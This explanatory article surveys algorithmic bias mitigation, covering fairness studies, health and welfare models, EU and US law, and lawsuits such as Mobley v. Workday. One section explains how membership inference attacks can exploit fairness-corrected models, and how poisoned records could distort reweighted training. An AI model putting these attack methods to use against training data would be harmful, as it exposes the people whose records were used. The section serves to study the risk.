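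The main reply to the surveillance argument is that inaccurate software gets innocent people arrested. Police arrested Alvi Choudhury for a burglary in a city 100 miles away that he had never visited, because software had confused him with another man of South Asian heritage. According to Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, Thames Valley Police said an officer had also compared the faces, so human checks don't always catch the software's mistakes. A UK Parliament committee has asked the Home Office how many such arrests there have been.

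More accurate face recognition protects people like Choudhury from false matches, but it also helps police find the people they are looking for. Whether that second effect is unjust depends on whom police put on their watchlists and where they park their vans. Poor accuracy is a bad protection against unfair policing because it harms innocent members of the same group. The surveillance argument therefore supports restricting what police may do with face recognition more than it supports leaving the technology inaccurate. It also gives people a good reason to refuse a face scan when a company won't say who will use it, since pictures collected to unlock phones could also train police software.

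### How a correction can expose people in the training data

A model corrected for bias can reveal whose records its developers used to train it. In a membership inference attack, an outsider who has a person's record tries to find out whether it was in the training data. This can expose sensitive information. For example, if the developers trained the model only on records of criminal defendants, finding that a person's record was included reveals that the person was a defendant.

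The attack works because models usually make smaller errors on records they were trained on. The attacker asks the model about the person and guesses "member" if the error is below some threshold:

*attack accuracy = (share of members identified + share of non-members identified) ÷ 2*

Random guessing gives 50%.

Chang and Shokri (2020), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, found that requiring equal error rates across groups can make this attack easier. A model may not find a general pattern in a group's records if they are few or varied. If the developers still require fewer errors for that group, the model can meet that requirement by memorising individual records.

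The first experiment trained a model on half of a dataset of 2,500 imaginary people. The smallest subgroup had only about 25 training records. The fairness requirement raised the model's accuracy on those records from 50% to 79%, but it also raised the attack's accuracy on the subgroup from 61.8% to 69.2%. For one person, the attack's accuracy rose from 63% to 93%. The risk to other subgroups barely changed.

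The effect varied in real data. The largest rise for any subgroup was about four percentage points in records of criminal defendants and 11 points, from 71% to 82%, in law-school records. The law-school subgroup made up 2.7% of the data. The model's accuracy on the subgroup's training records also rose by 11 points, but its accuracy on new people in the subgroup rose by only one point, so the subgroup lost privacy for almost no benefit. Its members belonged to the larger racial group, so the people most exposed are those whose outcomes are hard to predict, whether or not they belong to a racial minority.

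These figures are close to a worst case, because Chang and Shokri set the attack's thresholds using knowledge of who was in the training data. The risk also depends on the method used to correct bias. Adjusting the decisions after training, as Hardt and colleagues proposed, cut the attack's accuracy on the smallest subgroup from 64% to 55%. But it did so by levelling down, which reduced the model's accuracy for another subgroup from 86% to 48%.

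Newer results for face images suggest the opposite. In *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to detect smiles, using nine times as many photographs of one sex as of the other. They then corrected the resulting bias and attacked both the biased and the corrected networks.

| What the attacker tries to find out | Accuracy before correction | Accuracy after correction |
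|---|---|---|
| Whether a photograph was in the training data | 59.8% | 53.2% |
| The person's sex, from the model's answers | 56.5% | 47.5% |
| The person's sex, from the model's internal activity | 83.4% | 82.9% |

The correction made the model less confident about most of its training photographs, which gave the attacker less information to use. It also made the model better at detecting smiles.

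This doesn't overturn the earlier finding. The 2025 figures are averages, and most of the training photographs came from the majority, so the average risk could fall even if the minority's rose. Tian and colleagues also found a stronger attack that works only because of the correction. The correction tends to move the model's scores for majority and minority training photographs in opposite directions, while scores for other photographs show no such pattern. An attacker who has the model's answers from before and after the correction can use this difference to tell which photographs were used in training. Getting both sets of answers may be easy, since anyone can save a public service's answers, complain that it is biased and wait for the company to correct it.

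Fairness methods can also weaken security. Tian and colleagues cite earlier research in which fair models tended to be more vulnerable to attack than biased ones. For example, if a correction gives a small group's records extra influence, someone who adds a few false records for that group can distort the model more than they otherwise could. This would be easier if the data were gathered quickly from the internet without checking where it came from.

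### What European law allows

EU data protection law generally forbids organisations from processing "special categories" of personal data without a specific justification. *Article 4a* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act lists these categories, which include ethnic origin, religion, health, sexual orientation and biometric data that identify a person. Sex, age and nationality are not on the list, so a company can test for bias related to them under the ordinary rules.

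The AI Act of 2024 made an exception for developers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to let them find and correct bias. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved this exception to a new article. It now also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and developers and users of all other AI systems and models. The regulation's reasoning is that users can introduce bias too, and that systems outside the high-risk category can also do harm, for instance when they assess permit applications.

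The same safeguards apply to everyone. Processing must be strictly necessary, and the organisation must be unable to correct the bias with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It has to limit reuse, protect the data with measures such as replacing names with codes, and control and document who sees it. It may not pass the data to anyone else. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first, and record why it needed the data.

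These conditions would prevent a company from using the exception to publish a dataset like IBM's. But they make it harder to monitor a model after its bias has been corrected. Amsterdam's welfare model wrongly flagged different groups than before once the city began using it, and an organisation that has deleted its data would have to collect more to notice such a change. Deleting records also doesn't remove what a model has memorised from them. A company that trains a model on sensitive data, rather than only testing with it, should therefore check whether outsiders can tell whose records the model was trained on.

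European data protection authorities named the wider exception among their key concerns when it was still a proposal, according to Mondaq. European Digital Rights' (EDRi) *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) says the final law "weakens or complicates" safeguards on sensitive data. The written conditions are no looser than before, but far more organisations can now hold such data, and regulators will have to check that they all comply. The wider exception also imposes no duty to look for bias, so an organisation that doesn't want to find it can still decline to collect the data.

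## How often mitigation helps and how often it harms

Individual failures show only that a bias correction can do harm. To estimate how common harm is, researchers apply many corrections to the same datasets and count how often the results get better or worse.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, tried eight bias-mitigation methods on five tabular datasets (records in rows and columns, such as a bank's loan files) with four types of model. In 256 tests, they corrected for one protected characteristic and compared each group's selection rate with and without the correction.

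| Selection rate after correction | Clearly rose | No clear change | Clearly fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged group | 19 tests | 104 tests | 133 tests |
| Disadvantaged group | 164 tests | 84 tests | 8 tests |

The corrections usually helped the disadvantaged group and clearly hurt it in only 3% of tests, while the advantaged group did worse in about half of them. This differs from the levelling down that researchers have found in image classifiers. Unlike those classifiers, the corrected models in this study still got about 9% of their training records wrong, so a correction could move errors between groups, and the shift carried over to new records.

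Chen, Li and colleagues slightly overstate the pattern by calling it "zero-sum", meaning that one group's gain is another's loss. In two fifths of the tests, the advantaged group's selection rate did not clearly change. The newest method, MirrorFair, also raised the overall selection rate by 2.3 percentage points on average, so the number of favourable decisions was not fixed.

### When a transfer is harm and when it is the purpose

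Selection rates alone don't show whether the people who lost out were qualified, meaning that they had a good recorded outcome, such as repaying a loan. The average results for reweighting give a better idea.

| | Advantaged group, before | After | Disadvantaged group, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 48.9% | 44.6% | 34.8% | 38.5% |
| Recall | 70.4% | 64.6% | 60.5% | 66.1% |
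| False positive rate | 33.4% | 29.1% | 22.9% | 26.7% |

The false positive rate fell in the advantaged group, so fewer people got a favourable decision by mistake. Taking away an unearned advantage is a legitimate aim of bias mitigation. But recall fell too, so some qualified people lost out. In the disadvantaged group, selection rose among both qualified and unqualified people, and in lending the unqualified ones may default.

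Whether the loss of recall is unjust depends partly on scarcity, as it does with hospital scans. If a bank can fund only a fixed number of loans, shifting some from one group to another may be the only way to undo past favouritism. The answer also depends on whether the records of who qualified are accurate.

Chen, Li and colleagues then applied MirrorFair only to decisions about the disadvantaged group. Compared with correcting both groups, this raised the advantaged group's selection rate in 19 of 32 tasks and lowered it in only one. The disadvantaged group did about as well as before, and accuracy was similar in 28 tasks. Yet the gap in selection rates was larger in 16 tasks and smaller in one. A developer who looked only at the gap would have preferred correcting both groups, even though this selected fewer people from the advantaged group without further benefiting the disadvantaged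 group.

Correcting only one group raised the overall selection rate by 3.3 points instead of 2.3, so a lender would have to fund more loans. It also means treating applicants differently by group, which the law may forbid.

The results were similar when the researchers corrected for two characteristics at once, such as race and sex. The selection rate rose in 57 of 84 tests for the least favoured of the four resulting groups and fell in 41 for the most favoured. It rose in 23 tests and fell in 25 for the second most favoured group, so people with one advantage and one disadvantage could gain or lose depending on the method.

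### How often accuracy falls

An earlier study with the same lead researcher compared overall performance. In *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested 17 methods, some of them variants of one another, on the same five datasets with seven models. They ran 938 combinations in total, each 50 times.

Accuracy clearly fell in 66% of the combinations. Across 11 measures of performance, the average share of combinations with a clear fall was 53%. A fall counted as clear if it was too consistent over 50 runs to be chance, so some of these falls may have been small. The gap between groups clearly narrowed in 59% of combinations when measured by selection rates, in 52% when measured by recall, and in only 24% when measured by overall error rates.

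The researchers also compared each method with a deliberately crude correction, which replaces a random share of decisions, *q*, with whichever answer is more common in the data:

*new gap in selection rates = (1 − q) × old gap*

*new accuracy = (1 − q) × old accuracy + q × share of people with the more common outcome*

In the US census records, about 75% of people have a low income. Suppose a model is 85% accurate and its selection rates differ by 20 points between two groups. Replacing a random half of its decisions with "low income" cuts the gap to 10 points and accuracy to 80%. A more sophisticated correction is hard to justify if it loses more than 5 points of accuracy for the same reduction in the gap.

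Reweighting, the method Amsterdam used for Smart Check, did best overall. It improved both fairness and performance in 27% of runs and beat the crude correction in another 50%. The worst method, which adjusts a model's scores after training, reduced both fairness and performance in 68% of runs.

Across all methods, accuracy and fairness both got worse in 25% of runs. This figure counts single runs without testing whether the changes were due to chance. If random variation affected accuracy and fairness independently, a method that did nothing would also appear to make both worse in about a quarter of runs. The 68% figure is much too high to explain this way.

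Some failures came from judging a method by a goal it was not designed for. One method reverses decisions the model was unsure about. When developers set it to equalise selection rates, 1.3% of runs worsened both accuracy and the gap in selection rates, while 22.6% worsened both accuracy and the gap in error rates (recall and false positive rates combined).

### Combining several corrections

Developers can also combine corrections to a model's data, training and final decisions. *Cascaded Debiasing* (Ghai, 2022) compares nine single corrections with 50 combinations of two or three, on four datasets. On average, combinations were fairer than single corrections but performed worse. However, adding a correction did not always improve fairness or hurt performance, and models that did well on both became more common as the number of corrections grew. Developers would therefore have to test particular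 combinations rather than rely on the average.

Ghai also reports that corrections tended to wrongly give unfavourable outcomes to the advantaged group and favourable ones to the disadvantaged group, much as in the 2025 results.

Fairness requirements can reduce accuracy more when combined with other safeguards. *FAIRPLAI* (2025) imposed fairness together with differential privacy, which usually protects individual records by adding random noise. Accuracy fell on all five datasets, including from 80% to 51% on the census records, far worse than guessing "low income" for everyone. The comparison did not separate the effects of the two requirements, so privacy may account for much of the loss.

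### Public programmes that lost almost no accuracy

The cost in accuracy can also be close to zero. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied four programmes that could help only a limited number of people or places:

- A Kansas county could offer mental health support to 500 people at risk of going back to jail.
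- San Jose, California, had to choose which apartment buildings to inspect for safety.
- El Salvador wanted to find the 10,000 students most likely to drop out in one region.
- A hypothetical programme would help 1,000 teachers' appeals for classroom funds.

The first three used data from governments that were working with the researchers. In each case, the researchers set a separate threshold for each group to equalize recall without changing the total number selected. They chose the thresholds using data from one period and tested them on data from a later period.

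In Kansas, the uncorrected models' recall was 40% to 100% higher for white people than for Black people. After the correction it was nearly equal. In all four programmes, precision (the share of those selected who truly had the problem) changed by no more than one percentage point.

Rodolfa and colleagues suggest this is because, when a programme can help only a few people, many of those just above and just below the threshold need help. If the county moved 50 of its 500 places from people with a 50% chance of returning to jail to people with a 46% chance, it would expect to reach two fewer people who go on to return, so precision would fall by only 0.4 points. The researchers expect larger losses where a programme selects many more people, or where the model predicts much less accurately for one group.

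Some people lost out even though accuracy was equal, because there were only 500 places and each extra place for a Black resident meant one fewer for someone else. The results were also less stable for Hispanic residents, who made up about 11% of the people considered. The tests used past records, so they show whom the programmes would have selected but not whether the help kept anyone out of jail.

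### A health programme that predicted the wrong thing

The best-known successful mitigation changed what a model predicts. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the US health software that treated low use of care as a sign of good health when selecting patients for a programme of extra help. The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital, which automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3% for the programme.

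The software did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. At the cut-off for the top 3% of scores, Black patients therefore had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

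The researchers trained three new models in the same way, still without using race, but each model predicted something different. The table shows the results for the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among those selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
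| Cost of emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness made the model better at finding sick patients, which was the programme's job, but worse at finding expensive ones. An audit that measured accuracy by cost would therefore have shown a drop in accuracy. Some white patients would lose places in the programme, but mainly to sicker patients.

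The study's most quoted estimate is that removing the bias would raise the share of Black patients selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. This comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black ones, using health information that no model would have in advance. The 26.7% figure is a better guide to what a new model could achieve.

The software's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Changing the software to predict a combination of health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

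The maker, Optum, nevertheless called the study's conclusions "misleading" because health systems also use other information to choose patients, Morse reports in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*. Obermeyer and colleagues could check this at their hospital, where doctors reviewed many of the scores but their judgement corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted illness would have given 26.9%.

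### What separates the successes from the failures

Training a model to predict the wrong thing can make it both unfair and inaccurate, so correcting the target can improve both. Supplying missing information can also improve both, for example where thin credit files make lenders' scores less precise for minorities. If a model already predicts the right thing as well as the data allow, forcing the groups' results to match can't make its decisions more accurate and may make them less so. This loss of accuracy can be tiny, as the public programmes show, so it is not a reason to reject every rule that equalises results.

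Finding a wrong target requires knowledge of the field but may not require much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that a tool called AEquity used records of 1,024 patients to identify the problem with health costs as a target and help choose a better one.

How well mitigation appears to work can also depend on how realistic the test is. Both studies led by Chen split each dataset at random, so the people in the test came from the same place and time as those in the training data. Rodolfa and colleagues tested on later data, which is closer to real use. Amsterdam's corrected model looked fair on old applications but failed on new ones. *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility*, a study of models that predict prolonged opioid use, found that differences between patient populations can distort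 thresholds and give some groups less benefit. It recommends checking the results and thresholds for each group.

### Why the percentages may not apply to real systems

The large comparisons are not fully independent, because they share datasets. Both of Chen's studies used the same five, and Ghai's study used at least two of those. Chen, Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that 90% of fairness papers use no more than three datasets. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that researchers still use three datasets to test most methods for balancing fairness between groups with fairness between similar individuals. These are Adult (the 1994 census records), COMPAS and German Credit.

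These datasets are poor substitutes for real decisions. German Credit is so small that a test set of 30% of its records contains few people from the smaller groups. The outcome to predict in Adult is whether someone earned more than $50,000, which isn't a decision a lender or employer made. Companies rarely release better data, for privacy and legal reasons. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses 120 tasks from a 2018 US census survey, which is newer and more varied, but survey answers don't show the results of decisions by banks or employers.

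The recorded outcomes can be biased too. Suppose 100 women would all do a job well, but prejudiced managers rated 20 of them as poor workers. A model that correctly recommends all 100 would appear to be 80% accurate. So when a correction seems to reduce accuracy, some of the loss may be reduced agreement with past prejudice. One of the five datasets has the same flaw as the health software. Chen, Li and colleagues describe its task as predicting people's healthcare needs, but the dataset records how much care people used.

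The percentages also count tests, so they don't measure what share of people are harmed or how often corrections fail in practice. The comparisons give every combination equal weight, including methods that a careful developer would try once and discard. A careless developer might do only as well as the average, or worse.

Evidence from systems in use is harder to obtain, and it often doesn't measure the outcome that matters. Obermeyer and colleagues were still planning to put their correction into use when they published. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* describes how a team at a US health system spent two years developing a way to check predictive models for bias, and applied it to a model that staff use to offer patients extra support. A hospital could test whether such work improves health by comparing later emergency visits among patients whom only the corrected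 model selects with those among similar patients who were not offered support.

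## Effects on public trust, law and politics

Public reactions to bias mitigation can also cause harm. Someone who thinks a hiring program favours another group may stop trusting the program, and perhaps the employer, even if its decisions are accurate. Critics often say that mitigation erodes trust, but they may mean that people are angry about one incident for a few weeks, distrust a company for years, or lose confidence in AI or government altogether.

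No study appears to have linked bias mitigation to a lasting loss of trust in a company, in AI or in government. Researchers have instead measured people's immediate reactions to descriptions of algorithms. Gemini's images of racially diverse Nazis caused anger in February 2024, and politicians were still citing them more than a year later, but this doesn't show that users' trust in Google had fallen. To find that out, researchers would have had to question the same people before and after the episode.

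### How people judge a corrected algorithm

In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) report two experiments with 1,193 people in total. Participants read about an algorithm that helped either companies choose whom to interview or courts decide whom to release on bail. Some read that it treated every group alike. Others read that, among similar people, it was more likely to recommend members of groups that had historically suffered discrimination, or members of groups that had historically been favoured. The descriptions never named the groups.

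| Who judged the algorithm | Equal treatment | Priority for marginalised groups | Priority for privileged groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals, on hiring | Favourable | Favourable | Unfavourable |
| Conservatives, on hiring | Favourable | Unfavourable | Unfavourable |
| Racial minorities, on bail | Favourable | Favourable | Unfavourable |
| Racial majority, on bail | Favourable | Unfavourable | Unfavourable |

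All participants liked equal treatment and none liked a preference for the privileged, but they disagreed about giving priority to marginalised groups. Lima and colleagues attribute this disagreement partly to different beliefs about who is marginalised, if anyone is. Some participants first read two paragraphs about past discrimination in hiring or bail, which did not change their opinion of an algorithm that gave priority to marginalised groups.

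Most bias corrections don't fit neatly into any of these columns. An engineer who reweights training data may see the result as equal treatment, while a rejected applicant may see it as a preference for someone else. The experiments suggest public support depends heavily on which description people accept. They can't show how people would react to a particular correction, because the descriptions didn't cover the method or its effect on accuracy.

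People's views of an algorithm's fairness also depend on their own results. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) describes an experiment in which online workers learned that an algorithm had examined their work history and that they had passed or failed a qualification test. They also saw tables in which the algorithm's error rates were either similar across groups or very different. According to a survey of the field, *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Systems* (2021), people rated the algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour, and this outweighed the effect of learning that it was very biased against some groups. Complaints from people who lost out after a correction, and satisfaction among people who do well under a biased system, are therefore weak evidence of how fair the correction or the system is.

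A company that drops bias mitigation to avoid a backlash may also lose trust, because uncorrected bias can itself reduce trust. *Disparate Impact Diminishes Consumer Trust Even for Advantaged Users* (2021) tested an application that encouraged people to make better financial decisions but worked less well for one sex. The disparity reduced trust and willingness to use the application as much among participants who benefited from it as among those who were disadvantaged.

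### What the survey of welfare claimants measured

*Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025), a study of welfare claimants from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, asked 3,249 people in the US and UK how they would trade speed against accuracy in benefit decisions. The study often comes up in this debate, but it did not test bias mitigation. In two of its three surveys, participants chose between a public servant and an AI program that decided sooner but wrongly rejected more claims. On average, Americans accepted about 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections for each week saved, and British participants accepted five.

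Claimants were warier of the AI than other people were. On a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI), their answers averaged about six points lower in both countries. Other people also overestimated how willing claimants would be to accept the AI, even when paid for accurate guesses. A government that relied on a survey of the general public would therefore misjudge what claimants want.

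The British survey also asked how adopting each program would affect trust in the government. The less people wanted a program, the more trust they expected to lose, with a correlation of 0.77 among claimants and 0.84 among others (1 would be a perfect match). Expected loss of trust was more closely related to extra errors than to speed. A bias correction that caused more wrongful rejections might therefore damage trust in government, and one that prevented them might help. This is an inference, because the programs were hypothetical, none had been corrected for bias, and participants only predicted their future trust.

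Telling some British participants that claimants could ask a human for redress made no statistically significant difference to their preferences. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), a press release about the study, reports that trust rose slightly but the basic reluctance remained. It uses Amsterdam's Smart Check to illustrate the danger of losing public trust, though the study's participants were not asked about it.

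Dong and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who lost trust in one agency's AI also lost trust in AI at other agencies. A botched correction could therefore plausibly cause wider distrust, and so could an uncorrected system that makes false accusations.

### When closing a gap is itself illegal

US employers can face a lawsuit whether or not they correct a disparity. Suppose a company's screening software advances 60 of every 100 white applicants and 40 of every 100 Black applicants. If the company keeps using the software unchanged, rejected applicants can sue for disparate impact. They can win if the company has no business need for the practice that causes the gap, or if it refused an equally useful alternative with a smaller gap.

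If an employer lowers the passing score for Black applicants to reduce bias, white applicants can sue for disparate treatment. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust employment test scores, or use different cut-offs, on the basis of race or sex. Separate thresholds are among the most common bias corrections in computer science, but US employers can rarely use them.

The Supreme Court dealt with this conflict in *Ricci v. DeStefano* in 2009. New Haven had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates and the city feared a disparate-impact suit. Firefighters who had done well sued the city and won. The court held that an employer may discard results for racial reasons only if it has strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable, and that a statistical gap alone is not enough.

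Companies still have lawful ways to reduce a disparity. The court accepted that an employer may consider fairness to all races while designing a test, before anyone takes it. Correcting what a model predicts, as the maker of the US health software did, should usually be legally safe because the model never uses a patient's race. Reweighting is harder to classify because engineers use race to build the model, but the finished model applies the same rule to everyone. Courts have given little guidance on whether this counts as disparate treatment.

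Federal policy now pushes companies away from race-conscious corrections. In April 2025 President Trump directed the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. A March 2026 order told agencies not to do business with contractors that engage in "racially discriminatory" diversity activities, according to the FAR Council's *Agency Implementation of Executive Order 14398, Addressing DEI Discrimination by Federal Contractors*. A contractor that adjusts its hiring software by race might reasonably fear losing federal work. But neither order repeals the Civil Rights Act, so applicants can still bring disparate-impact suits themselves.

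### The case against Workday

The most closely watched of these suits is *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday sells software that employers use to manage and sort job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023 after applying unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs at firms that used its software. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, reports that some rejections came within hours. Mobley's résumé names Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which the plaintiffs say could have served as a proxy for race.

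Workday argued that it could not be liable because it was not the applicants' employer. The court let the case continue because a vendor acting as its customers' agent can count as an employer, as Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* explains. Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but allowed claims of disparate impact. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for applicants over 40 to sue together.

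Workday lost two more arguments in 2026. In March, Lin ruled that applicants, not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, HR Dive (2026) reports. In June, she refused to dismiss a claim that the software treats employment gaps as a sign of disability, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026).

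In September the plaintiffs asked the court to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that employers make the decisions and configure the tools themselves, and that no evidence shows its AI scored most of the 15,000. It also says the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

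That last comparison is weak evidence either way, because people who join such a suit have usually been rejected everywhere. Selection rates for each group, with and without the features, would be much more informative, but the data the plaintiffs obtained don't include applicants' ages. Their expert gave no opinion on what caused the disparities. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates, and Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

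The Workday case tests a popular form of mitigation, which is to build tools that ignore protected characteristics. Workday told HR Dive that it does not train its recruiting tools to use or even identify race, age or disability. That won't be much of a defence against disparate impact if the plaintiffs can prove their claims about Morehouse and employment gaps. They accuse Workday of reproducing existing bias, so the case is not an example of a correction that backfired.

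### The European Union and the United Kingdom

European law draws a similar line between direct discrimination, which resembles disparate treatment, and indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact. *Bias Mitigation Methods* (Waller, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2024) explains that direct discrimination under the UK's Equality Act means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic that they have, that others think they have, or that someone connected to them has. Good intentions are no defence, and an employer can generally justify direct discrimination only when it is based on age. Indirect discrimination is lawful if the practice is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

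A British employer that set a lower passing score for one race would probably be discriminating directly against candidates of other races. The Equality Act 2010 does allow some positive action. An employer may prefer a candidate from an under-represented group over an equally qualified one, but not as a blanket policy. Software that applies the same preference thousands of times is hard to reconcile with that limit. The EU's highest court has taken a similar view of automatic preferences for women. EU law now lets organisations use sensitive data to find and correct bias, but this doesn't make every correction lawful. Waller and colleagues conclude that inventors of new methods should check them against the law from the start, since many existing methods fit it poorly.

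UK public bodies have a legal duty to consider equality before they act. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by using live face recognition without properly checking whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court reached this ruling without finding that the software was biased.

### From Gemini's images to federal contracts

In the US, Gemini's images became an argument for changing federal policy. Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, refers to an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers. TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government* connects the passage to Gemini and to Meta's image generator. The order attributes the changes to training that put diversity ahead of accuracy, whereas Google had called the images a mistake.

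The order allows agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires factual accuracy and openness about uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from intentionally building in partisan judgments, unless users ask for them or can readily see them. These rules apply only to government purchases.

The detailed rules are milder than the order's language. The White House budget office's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (December 2025) gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Agencies must ask vendors for documents such as a usage policy and a summary of how the model works, and must give users a way to report violations. They can also ask for the results of bias tests. However, a vendor that refuses to fix a violation can lose its contract and have to pay for removing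 the model. The memo expires after two years unless the office extends it.

The main objection to the principles is that nobody has defined what would violate them. In August 2026, EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined three other organisations in asking the government's purchasing agency to drop the principles from its draft contract terms. They argued that words such as "objectivity" give developers nothing to measure, and that officials could use their own tests to pressure companies to adopt an administration's views. The July order shows how this might happen. It lists "systemic racism" and "unconscious bias" among the concepts that a model should not incorporate, but whether lenders or employers treat races differently is a factual question. If a model accurately summarised the research on that question, it could satisfy one principle and still be judged by an official to have broken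 the other.

### Colorado's law and its replacement

Trump's December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, extended the argument to state laws. It names only Colorado's, and says that the law's wording on "differential treatment or impact" could lead AI to produce false results. The order also set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones.

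Colorado's 2024 law required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. It defined algorithmic discrimination to cover only unlawful differential treatment or impact, but the order's quotation omits the word "unlawful". The law did not require equal selection rates, and it exempted systems whose sole purpose was to widen a pool of applicants or customers to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

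Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's law on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department (2026) joined the suit two weeks later. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, both by making companies prevent unintentional disparities and by excusing discrimination that promotes diversity. On April 27, a magistrate judge suspended enforcement with the agreement of the state's attorney general, because the legislature was planning a rewrite. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on May 14, apparently before any court had ruled on the equal-protection argument.

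Colorado's new AI law takes effect on January 1, 2027. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) lists what the new law removes, including the duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination, the required impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general. Companies must still tell people when an automated system played a part in an important decision. People who get an unfavourable decision can correct inaccurate personal information and, in some cases, have a human reconsider the decision. They can't sue under the law, and many industries are exempt.

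Polis had asked for changes when he signed the original law in 2024, and the legislature had postponed it before the federal challenge. LexBlog attributes the new version mainly to business pressure and the governor's working group, and says the federal challenge sped up the revision and strengthened the case for a narrower law.

### Do anti-bias duties distort what AI produces?

The argument that they do has some support. As the bank example showed, a rule that demands equal selection rates can make even a perfect model err. A vague duty could have a similar effect, because a company unsure what "reasonable care" means may decide that equal selection rates are the easiest thing to show a regulator and adjust its software to produce them. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026) reports that the Justice Department went further in its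 complaint, saying that Colorado's law would make developers "discriminate based on race, sex, religion, and other protected characteristics".

Colorado's AI law never took effect, so nobody can point to an output that it distorted. The argument that such laws distort outputs is also much stronger against a duty to equalise results than against a duty to test for bias, since testing a model doesn't change its answers. Opponents of testing duties have to rely on other objections, such as cost. The Justice Department also argued that making companies disclose information about their systems amounts to compelled speech, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked* (2026).

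Those who wanted to keep the duties argue that discrimination will now go unnoticed. Yellow Scene, a Colorado magazine, points out that a company must tell people about the AI's role but doesn't have to audit the AI, which leaves the person affected to find the problem. A rejected applicant can spot a wrong date in a file but can't see that the software advances 60% of one group and 40% of another, because that difference shows up only across many applicants.

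Ordinary civil rights law still applies to decisions made with software, but the Workday case shows how slowly it can work as a check on discrimination. Nearly four years after Mobley sued, the two sides are still arguing over whether the software scored most of the people who joined the age claim. Routine testing by vendors and employers could have answered that question years earlier. But any company that found a disparity would have faced a difficult choice, since US law can penalise it both for ignoring the disparity and for correcting it in the wrong way.
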